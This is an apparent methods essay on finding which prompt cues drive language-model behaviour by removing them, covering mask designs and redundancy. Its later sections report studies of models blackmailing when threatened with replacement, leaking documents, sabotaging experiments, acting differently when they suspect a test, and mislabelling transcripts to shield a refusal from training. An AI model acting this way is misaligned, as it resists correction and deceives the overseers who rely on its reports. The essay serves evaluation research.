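ProxySPEX was 15–25% more faithful than a weighted sum on average, and the features it chose for removal changed the output over 20% more. Its trees do worse when large interactions appear without their smaller parts. Redundancy doesn't cause this problem, because all the coefficients of an "or" except the constant are equally large. A tree that checks the cues one after another can represent an "or" exactly, but getting the data to learn it is difficult.

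#### Successors in 2026

ProxySHAP (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*) also fits boosted trees but calculates their interactions faster. It can then use the same runs to estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. On 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX with both small and large budgets. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more, interactions among k features need a budget much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the total number of features. When n is 64, n^(k−1) is 64 for pairs and 4,096 for triples.

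*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates every leave-one-out effect at once. If the model responds smoothly enough to partial removals, the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. But even perfect leave-one-out estimates miss redundant cues. The method can also remove groups of words, which helps if the experimenter already knows which passages duplicate each other.

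### Why random masks miss wide redundancy

Suppose that any one of r cues is enough to produce the output. The output then changes only when a mask removes all r. If each cue has a 1/2 chance of removal, this happens with probability 2^(−r). For ten redundant cues among 64, the expected number of such masks in ProxySPEX's smallest budget is

768 / 2¹⁰ = 0.75

There is a 47% chance that no mask removes all ten cues. In that case, the outputs are the same as if the model ignored all ten, so no surrogate can show that it uses them. The experimenter would need about 3,100 masks for a 95% chance of getting at least one that removes all ten. One such mask would still not be enough to identify the cues, because it would also remove 27 others on average.

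A high faithfulness score would not reveal the omission. Suppose the score being explained is the sum of one separate cue and this ten-way "or", each worth 1 point. Over random masks, the separate cue has a variance of 1/4, but the "or" has a variance of only about 1/1,000. A surrogate that captures only the separate cue therefore has an R² of 0.996.

Redundancy also conflicts with the assumption that few terms matter. An "or" over r cues needs 2^r − 1 Möbius terms, or 1,023 for ten cues, and about as many Fourier coefficients, each only 1/1,024 in size. But if aᵢ equals 1 when cue i is absent and 0 when it is present, the whole rule is

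f = 1 − a₁a₂…aᵣ

with a single product term. Butler and colleagues give a formula for converting Fourier coefficients into such terms, which makes redundancy much easier to read off a surrogate. It does not replace the missing data, because for a ten-cue term it multiplies errors in the coefficients by 1,024.

### Masks that remove more cues

A higher removal rate makes joint removals more common. ProxySHAP instead chooses the number of kept cues first, with every number from 0 to n equally likely, and then picks which cues to keep at random. A given set of r cues is therefore entirely absent with probability 1/(r + 1). The table shows the expected number of joint removals in 768 masks.

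| Redundant cues | Each cue removed half the time | Every number kept equally likely | Each cue removed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 192 | 256 | 622 |
| 5 | 24 | 128 | 453 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 70 | 268 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 37 | 93 |

To show that a cue is sufficient, the experimenter also needs masks that keep it and remove its r − 1 backups. If q is the removal rate, a mask does this with probability q^(r−1) × (1 − q), which is highest when q = 1 − 1/r. For two redundant cues the best rate is 50%, so ordinary random masks are ideal. For ten cues the best rate is 90%, which gives about 30 useful masks per cue.

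Removing most of the cues at once makes it hard to detect cues that work only in combination, because a mask that removes 90% of the cues keeps a given pair only 1% of the time. It also makes the input more unusual, so the placebos have to remove just as much. Mixing several removal rates is safer than choosing one high rate.

No removal rate helps if the backup is not on the list of cues being removed. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing passages can show which source drove a language model's claim. ContextCite, with 64 random masks per claim, scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's explanation is that the model could often produce the same claim from other passages or from memory, which editing the prompt cannot remove.

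When the cues are copies of the same fact, finding the copies first may work better than removing cues at random. Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages of a document that stated the required fact more than once. Masking only the location that a benchmark listed as the source left 76–94% of previously correct answers correct, but masking every known copy left only 20–53%. On three of the models, masking copies found automatically closed 78% of the gap between masking the listed location and masking every known copy. These figures come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the difference is large. A simpler rule that masked every occurrence of a key phrase lowered accuracy at least as much, but it covered three times the area and so removed more unrelated material.

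### Choosing a search method

Before any search, the experimenter should check that removing all the listed cues at once changes the output. If it doesn't, the list may be missing a cue. Otherwise, the best method depends on the number of cues and the kind of redundancy the experimenter expects.

| Number of cues | Expected pattern | Method | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Any | Every subset | 1,024 for 10 cues |
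| 10 to 20 | Redundant pairs | Balanced fraction, then joint removals | 32 for 15 cues, plus follow-ups |
| Dozens or more | A single cause | Remove half | 7 for 128 cues |
| Dozens or more | A few cues needed together | Delta debugging | Few if the set is small, up to about k² at worst |
| Dozens or more | Several cues, each enough alone | Keep one at a time | 128 for 128 cues |
| Dozens to hundreds | Unknown small combinations | ProxySPEX or ProxySHAP | 1,792 for 128 cues |
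| Dozens to hundreds | Many cues that can replace each other | Surrogate with mixed removal rates, plus keep-one tests | About 2,000 for 128 cues |

An experimenter who doesn't know what to expect can start with the keep-one tests, which take few runs and work no matter how many backups a cue has. If none of them preserves the output, the model needs a combination of cues, and delta debugging or a surrogate is the better next step.

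The experimenter can run all the masks for a surrogate or a fractional design at once, whereas a splitting search has to wait for each result. Splitting is also more sensitive to random errors, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each run has a 5% chance of giving the wrong result, a search of seven rounds goes wrong about 30% of the time. Running each step three times and taking the majority result reduces this to about 5%, but takes 21 runs instead of seven.

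## Removing prompt cues to explain what a language model does

When a language model leaks a document or quietly ignores a request, the possible reasons often correspond to passages in the prompt, such as an email about the model's replacement, an instruction that clashes with the company's plans, or a sentence revealing that the situation is a test. An experimenter can test these reasons by removing the passages. But if either of two passages is enough to produce the behavior, an experimenter who removes only one at a time may wrongly rule out both reasons.

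### A threat and a conflict of goals

A 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" found that models sometimes used blackmail when threatened with replacement. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) followed it up in *Propensity Inference* by independently varying 12 features of the prompt, including a threat to the model and a conflict between its goal and the goals of the people around it. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could act against people's wishes, for example by classifying a security alert as spam, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

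Six of the workplaces varied both the threat and the conflict. By design, about 6% of the runs there had neither, and about 19% had the conflict without any threat. The data therefore include all the combinations needed to test for redundancy, but the main analysis does not compare them. It fits the log-odds of misbehaviour as a sum,

log-odds = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where b is a baseline and each c is the effect of one feature F. This gives the threat a single effect, whether or not there is also a conflict. Suppose that either circumstance is enough to raise misbehaviour from 1% to 20%, and that having both adds nothing. With equal numbers of runs in each condition, the fitted sum would be badly wrong:

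| Circumstances in the prompt | True rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 7% |
| Threat only | 20% | 14% |
| Conflict only | 20% | 14% |
| Both | 20% | 26% |

Removing the threat from the full prompt does not change the rate. The fit predicts that removing it would nearly halve the rate, and that each circumstance roughly doubles the odds.

The reported results partly answer the question for one workplace, where a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips and the unsanctioned action is failing to send it. The Claude 4.5 models almost never did this without a conflict of goals, so a threat alone was evidently not enough. The results don't show whether the conflict was enough without a threat. The motive is also unclear, because the models often held the email back to ask the user for clarification, which could be reasonable caution. When Järviniemi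 and colleagues excluded this workplace and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran only one exploratory test for interactions, which left out both the threat and the conflict, and found none that were significant. They tested no further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects. That expectation is wrong for strongly redundant cues. They have published their transcripts, so anyone can count the misbehaviour in each combination of cues.

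Interactions are also hard to measure when misbehaviour is already nearly universal. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated dilemmas and found that misbehaviour rose to 98.7% without external feedback. Another circumstance that encourages misbehaviour could raise that rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, even if it has a large effect when feedback is present.

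Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, paired 14 goals with 18 harmful ways of protecting them and measured how strongly one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, preferred the harmful option. The goal's importance and the harm's severity had mostly additive effects on this preference. A simple sum of the two explained 56% of the variation in pairs held back from the fit, and adding an interaction between them raised this only to 59%. Every prompt contained both a goal and a harm, so the result does not show what happens when one is missing.

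### Cues that suggest a test

A model may behave better, or just differently, when the prompt looks like a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) added one of five short texts to 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, in English and five Indian languages. Four models each gave one response per prompt. The table shows how much each text changed the refusal rate compared with a plain opening that called the model a helpful assistant.

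| Added text | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation is a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 points | +3.9 |
| The same information as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The explicit statement raised refusal of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language. Each text was therefore sufficient to raise refusal on average, but no prompt contained two of them. Together, the first two texts would add about 23 points if they worked separately, but might add no more than 14 if they were redundant.

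Garg and colleagues use the last two rows to separate the effect of testing from that of monitoring, since both texts mention logging but only one mentions a safety team. The difference is 4.6 points. However, the safety team also checks "compliance with usage policies", while the other text mentions product improvement. A reminder of policies could make a model refuse more even if it doesn't suspect a test. Trying every combination of reviewer and review purpose would separate these explanations.

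In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests with different framings, again one at a time. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it instead added that the situation was real. If the grader sentence worked only by making models suspect a test, the other sentence should not have had the same effect. Perhaps both make the request seem more serious. An experimenter who tested only the grader sentence would probably have attributed the whole effect to test awareness.

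Nayan and colleagues also rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to add an explicit cue that the model was being tested. They measured how well 35 models could tell evaluation prompts from ordinary ones using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. AUROC fell by at most 0.102 in 21 models and held steady or rose by at most 0.077 in the other 14. Because the rewrite removed nothing, these modest changes don't show how much detection would suffer if the existing cues were removed, singly or together.

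A third experiment in the same paper does cross two cues, using 5,733 prompts in which format (benchmark or casual) varies separately from purpose (evaluation or ordinary use). Gemma2-9B-Instruct scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, where format and purpose tend to go together, but only 0.508 on these prompts. It correctly labelled over 90% of the benchmark-style evaluation prompts but almost none of the benchmark-style prompts for ordinary use, so it was relying on format. The best model scored only 0.622. Much of the models' apparent awareness of being tested was a response to multiple-choice layout and similar features, which single-cue tests would not have revealed.

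### Difficulties peculiar to prompts

The new wording of a rewritten passage may itself be a cue. Nayan and colleagues asked models whether they were under developer oversight, then reworded the questions neutrally without changing their meaning. Accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models. But small changes in phrasing had practically no effect in Järviniemi and colleagues' workplaces. Sensitivity to wording evidently depends on the task, so each experiment needs its own placebo. The experimenter can also check the replacement text for unintended cues. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), a study of how agents choose between groups of tools, automatically scans every user message for words that would favour one group.

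Removing one cue can also remove another. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a conflict of goals raised the odds that the Claude 4.5 models would write that they might be in a test, by up to a factor of two. Removing the conflict therefore also removes a sign of a test, and either removal could cause a change in behaviour.

Deleting a passage can leave the rest of the prompt incoherent. In Järviniemi and colleagues' design, the model's assigned goal and the conflict over it vary independently, so in about 8% of runs the messages describe a conflict over a goal that the system prompt never assigned. A deletion can also make the task harder. Jaipersaud and Creager placed the same choices between a goal and a harm in a simulated mailbox and gave the model less and less help:

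| What the prompt provides | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| The relevant messages, and a statement that only the harmful action will protect the goal | 45.3% |
| The relevant messages only | 25.4% |
| Neither, so the model must search the mailbox | 2.8% |

The last figure is weak evidence of good behaviour, because in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. It took the harmful action in about one in six of the remaining runs. Experimenters should therefore record refusals and unfinished runs separately. Otherwise, a deletion that only confuses the model can look like the removal of a motive.

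Outputs also vary from one sample to the next. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times per scenario. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 34% to 74%. Even a result of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Taking only the most likely response, as Garg and colleagues did, removes this variation but misses any change too small to alter that response.

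The most serious problem for joint removals is that the behaviour may be rare. GPT-5 took no unsanctioned action in ten of Järviniemi and colleagues' 11 workplaces, over a total of 5,309 runs, so there was no behaviour for a removal to change. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) crosses the source of a cue with how explicit it is. For 11 of its 15 models, fewer than 5% of responses in every condition showed awareness of a test. Differences between such low rates are hard to measure. Suppose either of two cues doubles the odds of a behaviour, and both together have no more effect than one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this redundancy in log-odds, an experimenter needs about 320 runs per condition if the behaviour occurs in 20% of runs without either cue, but about 4,200 if it occurs in 1%.

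One remedy is to adjust the scenario until the behaviour becomes common, but this can bias the result. If the prompt contains a threat while the experimenter adjusts it, the other details may end up being ones that are especially effective in combination with that threat. Removing the threat will then reduce the behaviour even if threats don't matter in general. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of circumstances and randomly chosen models.

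Another remedy is to read the model's probabilities directly. Jaipersaud and Creager asked a model for a one-word choice between the harmful action and refusal, and calculated its preference from the probabilities of the two answers. This can detect a shift from 0.1% to 0.2% without thousands of samples. When they asked the same model to act, it took the harmful action 98% of the time if it had chosen that action and 3% of the time if it had chosen refusal. They tested this only with short prompts and two possible actions, so an experimenter studying an agent in a long task still has to check that the choice predicts what the agent does.

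### A design for four cues

Suppose an email assistant sometimes leaks a confidential document, and its prompt contains four suspected cues. Each cue has a neutral replacement of similar length and style, so removing the cue leaves no gap.

| Cue | Passage with the cue | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The company is abandoning the goal it gave the assistant | The company is changing its office supplier |
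| Threat | New software will replace the assistant on Friday | New software will replace the printer system on Friday |
| Test | This conversation is a scored safety evaluation | This conversation uses the standard email format |
| Review | A manager reads all outgoing mail | A server sorts all outgoing mail |

Every version includes the assistant's goal, because without it there would be no conflict. The experimenter writes 20 stories around these passages and runs each of the 16 combinations ten times per story, which gives 200 runs per combination.

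| Part of the experiment | Conditions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on separate stories, all combinations | 16 | 320 |
| Every combination of the four cues | 16 | 3,200 |
| All four cues present but reworded | 1 | 200 |
| A second set of neutral replacements | 1 | 200 |
| All four passages deleted outright | 1 | 200 |
| All four cues, but leaking cannot help the assistant | 1 | 200 |
| Questions about what the prompt says | 16 | 320 |
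| Total | | 4,640 |

The experimenter adjusts the scenario during the pilot. The reworded version is the placebo for the joint removal because it changes all four passages but keeps their meaning. The second set of replacements and the deletions test whether the neutral passages are really neutral. In separate runs, the experimenter asks the model questions to check that it has detected the threat or the conflict. If it hasn't detected the threat, removing the threat can't show how it responds to threats.

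If the assistant leaks the document about half the time, the standard error of an interaction between two cues is about 7 percentage points with the other two cues fixed, and 3.5 points when averaged over their four combinations. This is precise enough to detect strong redundancy. These figures treat the runs as independent, but runs of the same story tend to resemble each other, so it is safer to estimate the standard error from the variation across the 20 stories.

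The most important comparisons to specify in advance are whether the conflict still affects the assistant's behavior when the threat is absent, and whether either affects it without the test cue. If the assistant leaks only when the prompt announces an evaluation, it may be playing the part that the scenario seems to call for. Even without the announcement, the story may still seem contrived enough to suggest a test.

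### One reason and not another

Even if a model's misbehaviour depends on a threat of shutdown, that is not yet evidence that the model wants to survive. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model that interferes with its own shutdown may tend to interfere with any process people have set up, or may simply be easy to manipulate with a prompt written to elicit that behaviour. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can keep the threat and change whether the action would help the model avoid shutdown. When the researchers tried this, they found only small effects, which is some evidence against strongly goal-driven misbehaviour. But they note that these edits were often subtle and that the models may not have understood them.

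Reversing the consequence is a stronger test. Cyber Magazine (2026) describes an experiment in which a model labels a transcript of another model refusing an instruction. The correct label is "non-compliant". In the standard condition, training will discourage whatever receives that label. In the reversed condition, it will discourage whatever is labelled "compliant", and in a third condition the label has no effect on training. Different explanations predict different results:

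| Why the model mislabels | Standard | Reversed | No consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect the refusal from training | Wrong label | Right label | Right label |
| It mistakes the refusal for compliance | Wrong label | Wrong label | Wrong label |
| It avoids marking anything for negative training | Wrong label | Right label | Right label |

Mislabelling was most common in the standard condition, where Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. This is evidence that the mislabelling was not just a simple mistake. However, the first and third rows are identical, so the three conditions cannot separate a wish to protect this refusal from a general reluctance to mark transcripts for negative training. Separating the two would require transcripts of behaviour the model has no reason to protect. Mislabelling was especially common when the transcripts concerned mass surveillance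 or AI welfare, which fits a wish to protect the refusal better than a general reluctance.

The model's own account can help, but it is weak evidence by itself. Lynch and colleagues also consider what a model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how it behaved in similar runs. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a payment from investors without describing this as fraud. In a similar run it recognised the problem and refused, so it was at least capable of seeing it. A model's failure to mention a belief is also weak evidence that it lacks that belief. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that the model suspected a test, although the models' internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary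 ones.

An experimenter needs several results to claim that the assistant leaked the document because of the conflict and not the threat. Removing the conflict should reduce the leaks with or without the threat. Removing the threat should make no appreciable difference in either case, with enough runs to rule out an effect that would matter. Rewording the passages should change little, the model should have understood both of them, and the pattern should hold across stories. To claim that the assistant leaked the document to protect its goal, the experimenter must also show that leaks become rarer when leaking no longer serves the goal. If the conflict and the threat are each enough to produce leaks without the other, neither is the only reason, and the experimenter should report that each was sufficient.
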